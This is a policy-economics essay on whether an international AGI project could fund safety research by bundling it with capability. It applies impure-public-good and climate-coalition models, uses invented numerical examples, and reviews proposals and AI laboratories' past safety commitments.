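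Either change would provide money for safety research. A lower cost would come from economies of scope, which already save 5, because separate work would cost 120. A higher outside price would give the project an advantage from exclusive supply: if nobody else sold the capability for less than 107, the project could charge 7 more without losing the customer. Together with what the state will pay for safety itself, this would just cover the cost of the research:

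8 (the state's own value) + 5 (savings) + 7 (exclusive supply) = 20.

If joint work saved 12 instead of 5, the project could manage without an exclusive advantage. If joint work saved nothing, the outside price would have to reach 112.

The state would pay the extra 8 only if the safety research depended on its buying the bundle. If other members would fund the research anyway, the state can wait and get it for free, so the most it will pay for the bundle falls to 100.

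The group can lose a large benefit because each state would lose a little by buying the bundle alone. Suppose there are ten states, and each bundle sold pays for safety research worth 8 to every state. A state that chose the bundle over capability alone would spend 15 more and create benefits of 80, but would receive only 8 of them. If all ten had to buy the bundle, each would spend 15 more and receive 80. A state that would never choose the bundle on its own could therefore sensibly support a ban on selling capability without safety research, provided the ban applied to every state.

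### How separate markets change the theory

In Cornes and Sandler's model, buyers could get more of either output only by buying both. Kotchen (2003), in *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption*, added ways to get each output separately. Someone who wants coffee and wants to protect tropical birds can buy shade-grown coffee, but can also buy ordinary coffee or donate to a conservation group. Other green products have only one alternative. A household can usually replace green electricity with ordinary electricity but may have no way to donate towards cleaner local air. Rainforest nuts may have no ordinary equivalent, though anyone can donate to protect rainforests.

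Kotchen's condition for the green product to survive when both alternatives exist is easy to restate for an AGI project. As in the basic model, a unit of contribution costs p and yields β units of capability and γ units of safety. Let m be the outside price of a unit of capability and f the cost of funding a unit of safety research directly. The project can attract buyers only if

p < βm + γf.

The project in the example meets this condition, since 115 is less than 100 + 20, but the customer still rejects it. Kotchen's condition compares the cost of the bundle with the cost of buying both outputs separately, and a state that values safety at 8 would not pay 20 for it. For a state that values safety at s per unit, with s below f, the condition becomes p ≤ βm + γs. Economies of scope can therefore make a project the cheapest way to produce both outputs without making it attractive to states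 that mainly want one of them.

Rearranging the condition shows what the project is really charging for safety. Once a state subtracts what the capability would cost elsewhere, it pays

(p − βm) / γ

for each unit, or 15 in the example. That is a bargain for a state that would otherwise spend 20 on the same research. But if the outside price of capability fell to 90, the project would in effect be charging 25 for safety. Even a state that cared a great deal about safety would then do better to buy capability from a company and fund the research directly. The bundle loses its last potential buyers once the outside price drops to 95.

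Kotchen finds that cheaper capability from outside the project could raise or lower the demand for safety if the two are complements. The lower outside price makes safety bought through the project more expensive, but states also acquire more capability, which may make them want more safety.

Separate markets also remove a reason not to free ride under joint production. In the basic model, a state that receives more safety from abroad hesitates to cut its own contribution because it would lose capability too. If a company sells capability, the state can cut its contribution and buy the capability it loses. Kotchen finds that, leaving income effects aside, buyers who use both the green product and its ordinary equivalent provide exactly one unit less of the public good for each extra unit provided elsewhere, as they would with a pure public good.

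### When the project reduces safety funding

If buyers cannot fund the public good directly, Kotchen's model implies that introducing a green product can only increase its supply. The supply could fall if buyers would otherwise have donated.

Consider a state with 90 to spend on capability and safety research, each of which costs 1 per unit. It buys 45 of each. An AGI project then offers a unit of capability for the same price of 1 and adds 0.2 units of safety for free. (The example is invented, but it follows Kotchen's reasoning.) For each unit it buys from the project, the state can cut its direct safety funding by 0.2 and still have as much safety as before, so capability effectively costs it only 0.8. How it responds depends on its preferences:

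| What the state wants | Capability | Direct safety funding | Safety from the project | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the preferences below, with no project | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| The largest sum of the square roots of capability and safety (substitutes) | 62.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 40 |
| The largest product of capability and safety | 56.25 | 33.75 | 11.25 | 45 |
| Equal amounts of both (complements) | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

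"Substitutes" here means that cheaper capability leads the state to choose less safety. In that case, the project supplies 12.5 units of safety but the state cuts its direct funding by 17.5, so the total falls from 45 to 40. The state prefers this outcome because it gets much more capability, but every other country loses 5 units of safety.

Kotchen's *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (2006) shows that under reasonable conditions green products can either help or harm both environmental quality and social welfare. Chan and Dinelli note that everyone can end up worse off, including the people who buy the green product. Suppose each of ten states gains 20 from cheaper capability but supplies 5 fewer units of safety, with each unit worth 1 to every state. A state that did this alone would have a net gain of 15. When all ten do it, each loses 50 from the reduced safety, for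 a net loss of 30. Chan and Dinelli prove that their cost-sharing scheme prevents an improvement in the green product from making everyone worse off, although some buyers may still lose.

States that treat capability and safety as substitutes, such as those that want AI mainly for protection, are the most likely to cut their funding for safety research. A government that funds its own safety institute could also decide that the institute is redundant once it joins the project. States that never funded safety research have nothing to cut, so any safety research their membership pays for is a gain.

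Safety may fall even if it complements capability. Chan and Kotchen (2012), in *A Generalized Impure Public Good and Linear Characteristics Model of Green Consumption*, study buyers who can choose between two green products that mix private and public benefits differently. If the product that is better at supplying the private benefit improves, buyers who use both products may end up with less of the public good, even if the two benefits are complements. The same could happen with two rival AGI projects if the one that did less safety research became more efficient.

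Chan and Kotchen also correct an error in Kotchen's earlier paper by showing that improving a green product can reduce its sales. Suppose each unit bought from the project in the table now provides 1.2 units of capability at the same price, and the state wants equal amounts of capability and safety. The state then buys 45 units from the project instead of 50 and raises its direct safety funding from 40 to 45. Total safety rises from 50 to 54 even though the project sells less, so a project's income may be a poor guide to how much safety research gets done.

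Limited supply could cause a further problem. *When Green Markets Backfire* describes how environmentally conscious consumers can displace ordinary consumers of green goods, who may then turn to polluting alternatives and cause more of them to be produced. Similarly, an AGI project that was short of chips might fill up with safety-minded states, while states that didn't care about safety bought capability from companies. The project's membership would look impressive, but it would have turned away the states least likely to pay for safety in any other way.

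### Experiments with green products

In theory, a bundle that gives buyers no new combination of private and public benefits should not change their behavior. In *Green goods*, Munro and Valente (2008) tested this with 66 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Each student divided ten tokens between themselves and a hardship fund for fellow students. Each token was worth 50p if kept and £1 if donated. The average donation was £2.42.

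The students also made the decision with an available ready-made bundle that paid £4.25 to the student and 50p to the fund. It was a bad deal because it wasted the value of one token, and only nine students took it. But the average donation fell to £1.67. Of the students, 42.5% gave less than they had without the bundle, while 21% gave more. Even students who rejected the bundle gave less on average when it was available (£1.85 instead of £2.29).

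Munro and Valente suspect that a bundle that mostly benefits the buyer gives people an excuse to be less generous. In a second experiment, they offered a bundle that favored the charity, and donations did not change. This counts against the simpler explanation that people move towards whatever amount they are shown.

A bundle more like a real product had a less certain effect. Engelmann, Munro and Valente (2012), in *On the behavioural relevance of optional and mandatory impure public goods*, let 247 students either take £8 and leave or receive £12 and buy a box of chocolates. Those who bought the chocolates could give some of their remaining money to Oxfam. One group could buy only ordinary chocolates for £2. Another could choose between these and the same chocolates for £2.25, with 25p going to Oxfam. A third could buy only the £2.25 version.

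| Chocolates on sale | Average share of £10 given to Oxfam |
|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 32.9% |
| Ordinary or with a 25p donation | 26.0% |
| With a 25p donation only | 30.9% |

The drop from 32.9% to 26.0% was not significant on the main test (p = 0.141). It became significant when Engelmann and colleagues excluded the students who took the £8 (p = 0.013), but that comparison may exaggerate the effect. Fewer students took the £8 when the 25p donation was optional, perhaps because the option gave some a comfortable way to stay and donate very little. Excluding those who took the £8 would then remove more non-donors from the first group than from the second.

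The third group resembles a market in which every supplier of capability must fund some safety research. Students in this group gave more than those with the optional donation (p = 0.05), but no more than those who had only ordinary chocolates. Removing the unbundled option therefore seems to have prevented the fall in giving, though a compulsory 25p was too small to raise the total.

These percentages come from students spending a few pounds of an experimenter's money, so they are weak evidence of how much funding governments would withdraw after negotiating a budget. But governments also look for excuses to spend less, and one that belonged to a project with a tiny safety budget could tell its parliament that it was already paying for AI safety. If the experiments are any guide, the risk of displacing other funding would be greatest for a project that did only a little safety research.

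### The outside price in late 2026

In late 2026, governments can already buy capability without joining an international project, because several companies sell access to frontier models. Governments can also download somewhat weaker models whose developers publish the weights, and run them on their own computers. These open-weight models keep the outside price down by limiting what companies can charge for similar work.

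None of these systems is AGI in Forethought's strict sense, so an AGI project might have something better to sell. Suppose an open-weight system costs 40 to use and the project's system is worth 67 more to the state. This is equivalent to an outside price of 107, so the state in the earlier example would pay at most 107 + 8 = 115 for the bundle. If competitors narrowed the difference to 30 by copying frontier models or through their own research, the state would pay at most 40 + 30 + 8 = 78. Exclusive supply could therefore fund safety research only while the project stayed well ahead.

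The outside price also varies between states. A government may pay extra for guaranteed access if it fears that a foreign supplier or an export ban could cut it off, while a government with frontier companies at home has less to fear. An AGI project would probably appeal most to states that have trouble getting capability elsewhere, and least to states whose companies know how to build it. This is a problem for the kind of project Forethought mainly considers, because it includes the United States. The American government could raise the outside price for other countries by restricting what its companies sell abroad, but open-weight models from elsewhere would limit the increase.

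## Membership: private side benefits compared with members-only benefits

Each state would have to decide whether to join an agreement to fund safety research, and a state that stayed out could still read the published research for free. In models of climate agreements, giving contributors a private benefit usually doesn't bring in more members, and it can reduce membership. A members-only benefit is more promising if it grows with membership or if outsiders cannot produce it themselves.

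### When a coalition holds together

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, distinguish stability from profitability, which only requires that members do better than they would with no agreement. An agreement can easily be profitable but unstable. For example, ten states may all prefer a full agreement to none, while each would most like to be the only state outside it.

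In the usual model, each state first decides separately whether to join. Members then choose the contributions that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. A state considering leaving expects the remaining members to stay together and choose new contributions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten states can contribute either 1 unit or nothing to a project. A contribution costs 1 and gives every state safety worth g = 0.22. The ten states together gain 2.2 from each contribution, so they should all contribute, but a state acting alone would pay 1 to get 0.22.

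A coalition of n states gains 0.22n from each member's contribution. With four members that is 0.88, less than the 1 contributed, so they contribute nothing. With five it is 1.10, so they all contribute, and each gets 1.10 − 1 = 0.10. If one of the five left, the other four would stop contributing and the state that left would get nothing, so all five stay. The five outsiders get 1.10 each and do not join, since a member of a six-state coalition would get only 0.32.

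The stable coalition is the smallest group that finds it worthwhile to contribute. Each of its five members stays because leaving would end the project. A sixth member would not have this reason to stay, since the project could continue with five.

If each contribution were worth 0.11 to every state, all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.10. If it were worth 0.60, only two would join, although a full agreement would give each state 5. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, report that the literature usually finds this pattern, in which stable coalitions are large when there is little to gain from cooperating and otherwise tend to be very small. According to Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, the economist William Nordhaus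 called this the "small coalition paradox".

The result depends on what a departing state expects the others to do. If one departure ended the whole agreement, any profitable agreement would also be stable. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest writing such a rule into a treaty, as the Maastricht treaty did. But the rule would be hard to believe, because if one of the ten states left, the other nine would get 0.98 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping.

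Carraro and Siniscalco also consider what happens if states that reject one agreement can sign another. Several coalitions then usually form, and a single agreement among all the states is never an equilibrium in the simple climate model they discuss. For AGI, that could mean two or more rival projects.

### Private side benefits in three climate models

Climate policy has large private side benefits, which economists call ancillary benefits or co-benefits. A country that burns less coal almost immediately gets cleaner air, healthier people and better harvests. Finus and Rübbelke cite a 2000 survey by the economist David Pearce, in which estimates of the side benefits for the United States ranged from 0.07 to 6.67 times the benefits of slowing climate change. European estimates ranged from 0.98 times in a British study to 6.93 times in a German one. These estimates are old and vary widely,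 but many put the side benefits at least as high as the climate benefits.

Finus and Rübbelke tested whether such side benefits bring more countries into climate agreements. They used three standard models with identical countries, first in a 2008 discussion paper and then in a journal article, *Public good provision and ancillary benefits* (2013). In the 2008 paper, side benefits never raised the maximum size of a stable coalition, and in one model they reduced it.

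#### Contribute or don't

Their simplest model works like the ten-state example. Suppose a state that contributes also gains h for itself. A coalition of n now gains 0.22n + h from each member's contribution, so it needs fewer members before contributing is worthwhile. The stable coalition is the smallest whole number that is not below

(1 − h) / g.

| Private benefit (h) | States that contribute | Combined payoff of all ten states | Best possible combined payoff |
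|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| 0.44 | 3 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.80 | 10, without an agreement | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With h = 0.44, three states are enough to make contributing worthwhile, so the fourth and fifth members can leave without stopping the project. Safety falls from 5 units to 3. The ten states are worse off in total, even though contributing has become more attractive.

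Once h reaches 0.78, a state gains at least 0.78 + 0.22 = 1 from its own contribution, so every state contributes without an agreement. A large enough private benefit can therefore solve the problem, but one that falls slightly short leaves only two contributors. Finus and Rübbelke set aside the case in which every state contributes anyway, because the states then don't need an agreement.

#### Contributions of any size

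In the second model, states can contribute any amount, and each extra unit costs more than the last. As in the earlier ten-state example, contributing q costs q²/2, and each unit gives every state safety worth 1 and also gives the contributor capability worth a. Each member of a coalition of n contributes a + n, and each outsider contributes a + 1.

If one of n members leaves, it cuts its contribution by n − 1, and the other n − 1 members each cut theirs by 1 because their contributions now benefit one fewer member. The state that leaves therefore loses 2(n − 1) units of safety. It saves (n² − 1)/2 in costs, after subtracting the capability it gives up. With four members, a state would lose 6 and save 7.5 by leaving, so it leaves. With three, it would lose 4 and save 4, and Finus and Rübbelke assume that an indifferent state joins.

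The value of capability, a, does not appear in either figure. It raises members' and outsiders' contributions by the same amount, so it does not affect the decision to leave, and the stable coalition has three members whatever a is.

Such a small coalition achieves little. With a = 10, three members raise the total supply of safety from 110 to 116, while the best amount is 200. They recover about 12% of the net benefit that the ten states lose by deciding separately (48 of 405), and this share would be the same if capability were worth nothing.

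#### Safety that becomes less valuable

The third model adds the assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. When a coalition does more, outsiders do less, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. With three or more countries, no coalition of more than two is stable, with or without side benefits.

Side benefits sometimes let two countries cooperate where they otherwise wouldn't. With three countries, a pair is stable if the ratio of benefits to costs is below 0.41, and side benefits can raise that limit to 0.59. With seven countries, they raise it only from 0.07 to 0.08, and with ten they make almost no difference. If there are at least four countries and a pair would have cooperated anyway, larger side benefits reduce the share of the possible gain that the pair achieves.

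Finus and Rübbelke conclude that private benefits give states a reason to act with or without an agreement. This makes the agreement less important, but the benefits are still useful. In the second model, raising a from 0 to 10 adds 100 units of safety, while a three-member coalition adds only 6. Someone who cares about the amount of safety research might reasonably care more about a than about the number of signatures.

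All countries in the models are identical, whereas real side benefits vary and seem to be larger in developing countries. The models also leave out ways a country can clean its air without protecting the climate, such as removing sulphur from power-station smoke. Finus and Rübbelke recommend adding both complications in future work.

### Benefits that only members receive

A state that leaves a climate agreement can still clean its own air. Suppose instead that the project gives its benefit only to members. In the contribute-or-don't example, a flat benefit of h per member leaves the result unchanged. With h = 0.44, three members are again enough, and joining again costs each further state 1 and returns only 0.22 + 0.44 = 0.66. If h reached 0.78, all ten states would join the project instead of contributing on their own.

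The result changes if the benefit grows with membership. Suppose each member receives 0.1 for every state in the coalition, so the benefit is worth 0.4 with four members and 1.0 with ten. A member of a coalition of n gets

0.22n + 0.1n − 1.

Three members would lose money by contributing, but four would gain 0.28 each. After that, a state compares its payoff inside with what it can get by staying out:

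| Members already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Does another state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 | No |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.10 | No |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.32 | No |
| 7 | 1.56 | 1.54 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.76 | Yes |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.98 | Yes |

Coalitions of four and of ten are both stable, but the ten states' combined payoff is 6.4 with four members and 22 with ten.

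Once seven states have joined, the rest start to join too. An eighth state gains 0.8 from the members-only benefit and 0.22 from its own contribution to safety, a total of 1.02, which is just above the cost of 1. The seventh gains only 0.92. With a flat benefit, the calculation is the same for every state that isn't needed to keep the project going, so there is no such tipping point.

A coalition of seven is still unstable. An outsider would gain by joining, but a member would also gain by leaving, since it gets 1.24 inside and could get 1.32 outside. If a member leaves before an outsider joins, the coalition may shrink back to four. In a coalition of eight, every member does better by staying.

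#### Getting past the tipping point

One solution is a treaty that takes effect only when eight states have signed. If one of the first eight refused, there would be no project and it would get nothing. Hoel and de Zeeuw cite earlier work in which such a minimum-participation rule enlarges a stable coalition by preventing states from leaving one at a time. A pure public good needs the rule permanently, and members may be tempted to drop it when someone leaves. Here the rule can lapse after the eighth signature, because the remaining states join out of self-interest.

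Existing members could also pay others to join. When a fifth state enters a coalition of four, it is 0.28 worse off than it would be outside, while the four members together gain 1.28, so they could compensate it and still benefit. But each of the four could then do better by leaving and letting the others pay. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) review research on this problem in *Back to Kyoto?* and report that, among identical countries, payments enlarge a coalition only if an initial group has committed to staying.

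#### When a state can build the capability alone

A coalition can hold together for reasons other than benefits that grow with membership. In the version where states can contribute any amount and capability is worth 10 per unit, each of the ten states receives a payoff of 200 in a full coalition. Suppose one state leaves and the other nine each contribute 19.

If a state that leaves the coalition can still turn its own spending into capability, it contributes 11 and gets a payoff of 231.5, which is why the coalition breaks up in Finus and Rübbelke's model. If only members can obtain capability, a state that leaves contributes 1 for safety and gets 171.5, so it prefers to stay. The full coalition is then stable even though the value of a unit of capability does not grow with membership. In this example, a members-only benefit of at least 7 per unit is enough to keep all ten states in the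 coalition.

Capability is a private side benefit for some countries and a members-only benefit for others. The United States could leave an AGI project and still build advanced systems, but a country with no frontier laboratory could not. The United States would therefore have the least incentive to stay, even though it is probably the hardest member to replace.

Buying capability from a company has a similar effect to building it. In the contribute-or-don't example, a state loses only 0.22 by leaving the full coalition, so it would leave if buying from an outside supplier gained it more than 0.22 after the cost of the purchase.

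Each new state could increase the benefit of membership by bringing chips, engineers or data that improve the systems available to all members, until crowding or rivalry among members outweighed the gain. No one has measured how quickly an AGI project's benefits would grow with membership, so the figure of 0.1 per member only illustrates the mechanism.

### Linking climate agreements to research

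Environmental economists have studied an arrangement closely resembling the AGI proposal, in which countries must cut emissions to take part in shared research. Emission cuts benefit everyone, while members can keep at least some of the research to themselves. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1995) model an environmental agreement that is profitable but unstable by itself, which countries stabilise by linking it to a stable research agreement.

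*Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* (El-Sayed and Rubio, 2014) describes a later version by Carraro and Siniscalco (1997). Each country has one firm, and all the firms compete in one world market. Research reduces both pollution and production costs, so a firm whose government stays outside the agreement competes against firms with lower production costs. In a numerical example, every country joins. Rubio notes, however, that Carraro and Siniscalco did not calculate how much the countries gained. The small coalition paradox makes those gains worth calculating.

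#### Technology that gets better with more users

The economist Scott Barrett was less optimistic in a 2006 paper about "breakthrough" technologies, which would eliminate emissions. He studied a pair of treaties, one to fund the research and another to adopt the results, and found that they generally did no better than a treaty on emissions. The exception was technology with increasing returns, which becomes more worthwhile as more countries adopt it. The benefit in the ten-state example grows in a similar way.

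Hoel and de Zeeuw reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that extra research makes the technology cheaper to adopt. In their model, adoption by one country is worth 1 to each of the N countries, and a country will adopt the technology by itself if the cost falls to 1. Two cases are possible:

- If it would take research spending of more than N(N − 1) to bring the cost that low, countries will not do it separately. A stable coalition can form, but it is again the smallest one that breaks even, and its members gain very little.
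- If less spending is enough, there is an outcome in which every country contributes to the research and adopts the technology without a treaty. A coalition then forms only if it can do better than that. It has to be fairly large, and Hoel and de Zeeuw find that it can substantially raise average welfare.

With ten countries, the dividing line is spending of 90. The second case can produce a large coalition even though the research is a public good, because if one country leaves, the coalition collapses and every country returns to funding the research separately. This requires countries to expect one another to fund the research without a treaty, which is a strong assumption about states that are tempted to free ride.

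#### Sharing results and sharing costs

In El-Sayed and Rubio's model, members share all their research and jointly decide how much to invest, but some of the knowledge also reaches outsiders. At most six countries join, no matter how many are affected by climate change. As more knowledge leaks out, membership falls to three, the same number as in the second of Finus and Rübbelke's models.

They also consider an agreement that requires members only to share their results and lets each decide how much to invest. Every country joins, regardless of the leaks, but the agreement achieves only a small part of the possible gain. Countries are willing to join for the shared results, but an obligation to invest more for one another's benefit deters them. An AGI project that let each state choose its own safety budget might similarly attract many members but add little safety research.

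Rubio later found that full membership can come with large gains if climate damage is severe enough to justify developing a zero-emission technology and little of the members' research leaks to outsiders. A country that leaves then loses access to the others' research and has to invest more than it did as a member, so leaving no longer saves money. This supports the idea that an agreement can hold together because outsiders find the benefit hard to produce. The condition on leaks would be hard for an AGI project to meet if its published safety research also helped outsiders build more capable systems.

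States might not choose to link capability and safety even when linking them would work. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, analyse a game in which countries first vote on whether to combine a public-good agreement with an agreement on something like research. Combining them can increase cooperation on the public good but reduce cooperation on research, because some countries would join the research agreement only if it came without other obligations. Similarly, states that want a capability club might vote against requiring its members to contribute to safety.

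### Would members really exclude a free rider?

A members-only benefit encourages contributions only if states believe they will be kept out if they refuse to contribute. Buchner and colleagues examined this problem after the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. They asked whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could bring the United States back by offering research cooperation to countries that cut their emissions.

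One study simulated a world economy divided into six regions. Some research benefits reached every region, and an extra part reached only those that cooperated. When this members-only part was large enough, all four regions gained from cooperating on both issues, and none wanted to leave.

The threat to exclude the United States was much weaker. At one plausible setting, the EU's payoff for 1990 to 2050 was 27.93 if it excluded the Americans from research and 27.98 if it worked with them even though they did nothing about emissions. Once the Americans had refused to cut emissions, excluding them would not have changed that and would only have deprived the EU of a research partner. The United States did best by joining the research and ignoring the emission targets (22.64, compared with 22.54 for joining and meeting the targets and 22.36 for being left out), so it had a strong incentive to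 test the threat.

The differences are small, and the EU's payoff from exclusion rises and falls irregularly as the members-only part increases, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Exclusion was credible at some settings in the period up to 2010, but Buchner and colleagues conclude that the threat is unlikely to work.

They also simulated an agreement among the four regions to cooperate on research, with no emission targets. The agreement was stable, but it raised global emissions by about 13% in 2010 and nearly 50% in 2050, compared with a world in which only the EU, Japan and Russia kept to their Kyoto targets. Research made production cleaner, but it also made economies grow, and growth had the larger effect on emissions. By analogy, an AGI project that dropped its safety requirement to keep an important member could speed up capability without funding the safety research meant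 to accompany it.

#### What the benefit grows with

The same weakness can appear in the ten-state example. Suppose the members-only benefit depends on how many states are inside, and nine states have paid but the tenth refuses. Each of the nine gets 1.88 if they exclude the tenth and 1.98 if they admit it anyway. The tenth gets 2.98 if it is admitted without paying and 2.20 if it pays, so it has good reason to hold out.

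If the benefit depends instead on how many states contribute, the nine get 1.88 whether or not they admit the tenth, so they lose nothing by excluding it. A threat of exclusion is therefore more believable if an AGI project improves because members supply money and chips than if it improves because each new country brings a large market or useful data. A state with a big market could expect the others to let it in on easy terms.

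The nine might also refuse in order to avoid setting a precedent. If admitting the tenth state led one of them to stop paying as well, the remaining eight would get only 1.76 each, less than the 1.88 they had when they kept it out. A model in which states decide only once omits this concern, but the members of a project lasting years would have to consider it.

Members may also want to exclude states that are willing to contribute. Carraro and Siniscalco discuss a case in which each member's payoff first rises and then falls as a research coalition grows, because a technological advantage is worth less once many competitors share it. The countries then divide into members, free riders, and countries that want to join but cannot. In the ten-state example, another contributor gives each existing member 0.22 of extra safety, but the members would still turn it away if its arrival reduced their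 private benefit by more than 0.22.

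## How much of the project's gains reach safety research

A project could keep all its members, earn them far more than they would earn separately, and still do no safety research. Its earnings limit how much safety research the members could fund before one of them would do better by leaving. But the amount they choose to fund depends on who sets the budget and what those people gain from each way of spending it. The safety share is the fraction of the budget that the project reserves for safety research.

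### A project that can afford safety research but doesn't want it

Suppose five states each pay 100 into a project (the numbers are invented). Each unit spent on capability returns 1.6 to the members, who split it in proportion to what they paid. A state working alone would get 1.2 per unit. Each unit spent on safety research is worth 0.1 to each of fifty states, including the five members.

With a safety share of x, each member gets 160(1 − x) from capability and 0.1 × 500x from safety research, or 160 − 110x in total. A state that left would get 120 by spending its 100 alone. If the other four carried on, it would also get 0.1 × 400x from their safety research. It therefore stays as long as

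160 − 110x ≥ 120 + 40x,

which means a safety share of at most 26.7%.

| Safety share | Member's return if it stays | Member's return if it leaves | Worth of the safety research to each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| 10% | 149 | 124 | 5 |
| 20% | 138 | 128 | 10 |
| 26.7% | 130.7 | 130.7 | 13.3 |
| 40% | 116 | 136 | 20 |

In general, the limit is

(R − r) / (R − g),

where R is the return on capability inside the project, r is the return to a state acting alone, and g is what a unit of safety research is worth to one state. If better outside options raised r from 1.2 to 1.5, the limit would fall to 6.7%. If a treaty banned states from building AGI on their own, so that a state that left simply kept its 100, r would be 1 and the limit would rise to 40%.

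But the members have no reason to approach the limit. When one unit moves from capability to safety, the five of them together lose 1.6 and gain 0.5, so each member prefers a safety share of zero. The same unit would be worth 5 to all fifty states combined. Better cooperation among the members wouldn't help, because they would still ignore the benefits to the 45 states outside. A share of 26.7% would leave the members 147 worse off in total and the other 45 states 600 better off.

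The members want exactly zero because the example makes every unit of safety research equally valuable. Suppose instead that the first unit is worth 0.5 to each state and each further unit is worth 0.002 less than the one before. The five members would then choose a share of 18%, where another unit is worth 1.6 to them together. That is well below the roughly 29% they would accept before any of them left. The fifty states together would do best with 47%.

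### Research that rivals can use

Companies make a similar choice when they fund research that outsiders can read. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that firms do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when their rivals use it. In their 2020 working paper of the same title, they used patent citations to trace who had built on 800,000 publications by American public companies from 1980 to 2015. Citations by rivals grew faster than citations by the companies themselves. The researchers suggest that the conflict between using research and having rivals use it may be connected with a shift in corporate spending from scientific research to product development.

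In the basic joint-product model, a state loses nothing when others use its safety research, but a company may lose customers. Suppose a finding costs 8 and earns the company 10 through its own products, but publication would let rivals take 3 of its profit. The company gains 2 if it keeps the finding secret and loses 1 if it publishes, so a rule requiring publication could stop the research.

Safety research may suffer less from this than other corporate science. A company can benefit when a rival avoids an accident, because an accident might bring strict rules for the whole industry. But if a safety method also improves products, a rival that adopts it becomes a stronger competitor.

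*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) studies the 1920s and 1930s, when inventions increasingly relied on science that American universities could not supply. The companies likely to invest in research were large, close to the technological frontier, and in industries with few competitors. An AGI project with a monopoly would fit this description, so it might do more research than a laboratory with several close rivals. But those companies wanted research for their own inventions, so their example gives little reason to expect a monopoly to pay for research that mainly helps outsiders.

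Public research can also displace private research. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) reports that inventions from universities and public institutes reduce companies' demand for their own research, while advances in abstract knowledge alone bring little or no response. If AI companies behave the same way, they might cut their safety teams when an AGI project publishes finished tools, and ignore the project when it publishes only theory. People trained at universities helped companies innovate, so the project might do more for outsiders by training safety researchers than by publishing some of its papers.

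These studies concern companies and patents, and safety research may lead to few patents. They support the general idea that organisations fund knowledge they can use themselves and fund less of it when competitors benefit, but we can't use them to estimate what share of its budget a group of governments would spend on safety.

### Promises by AI laboratories

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people and promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided that much and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team.

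OpenAI's promise tied the 20% to its computing power in 2023, so even if the company had kept it, the share would have shrunk as computing power grew. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power promises 20 of them to safety research, then doubles its supply every year (an invented rate). After four years it has 1,600 units, and the promised 20 are 1.25% of the total. To prevent this, a charter for an AGI project would need to specify a share of each year's budget.

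Anthropic had made a different kind of promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under such a promise, a company that wants to keep building has to do whatever safety work its next model requires, though no budget is set. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

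In the illustration, the share of its gains that the project can devote to safety also depends on the size of its lead, and shrinks as outside developers catch up. A competitor's progress can therefore weaken a safety commitment even if nobody at the company or project has changed their mind about the danger.

In August 2026, as part of an effort to improve alignment and security, Anthropic transferred staff and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A laboratory can evidently redirect people and equipment quickly when its managers want to, but the managers can also reverse the change. A state that joined an AGI project partly for its safety research would want such a change to last longer than the managers' concern about a recent incident.

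No leading laboratory appears to publish regular, audited figures for its spending on safety research. Such figures would also be hard to interpret. A pause that delays products may cost a company a great deal without adding to its safety budget. A large safety budget may also include work the company would have done anyway to improve its products.

### What the project proposals leave open

Forethought proposes a treaty organisation in which countries buy equity, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the American government, its allies and AI companies, and compares it to the F-35 fighter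 programme. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, puts forward a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* outlines one body for safety research and another for access to frontier AI, and suggests that the two could merge.

The plans differ considerably in how they treat safety, but none states a budget for safety research, either as a sum of money or as a share of spending. The separate safety body would not need to set a share, because it would spend everything on safety research.

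| Proposal | Who would set the safety budget | Main safety provision |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The United States, by simple majority | A responsible scaling policy, approved by two thirds of the votes |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not specified | No stronger systems until existing ones are provably safe |
| Belfield | Probably the United States, after consulting allies | Risk assessments and tests before, during and after training |
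| Bostrom | The company, within its host government's rules | Safety standards set by the host government |
| *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separate bodies | The safety body's contributors | A body devoted to safety research |
| *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, combined body | Not specified | An expectation that it would do safety research |

#### Who votes on the budget

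Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founding members would hold a combined 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries that agree not to train frontier models without its permission, and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which could not vote.
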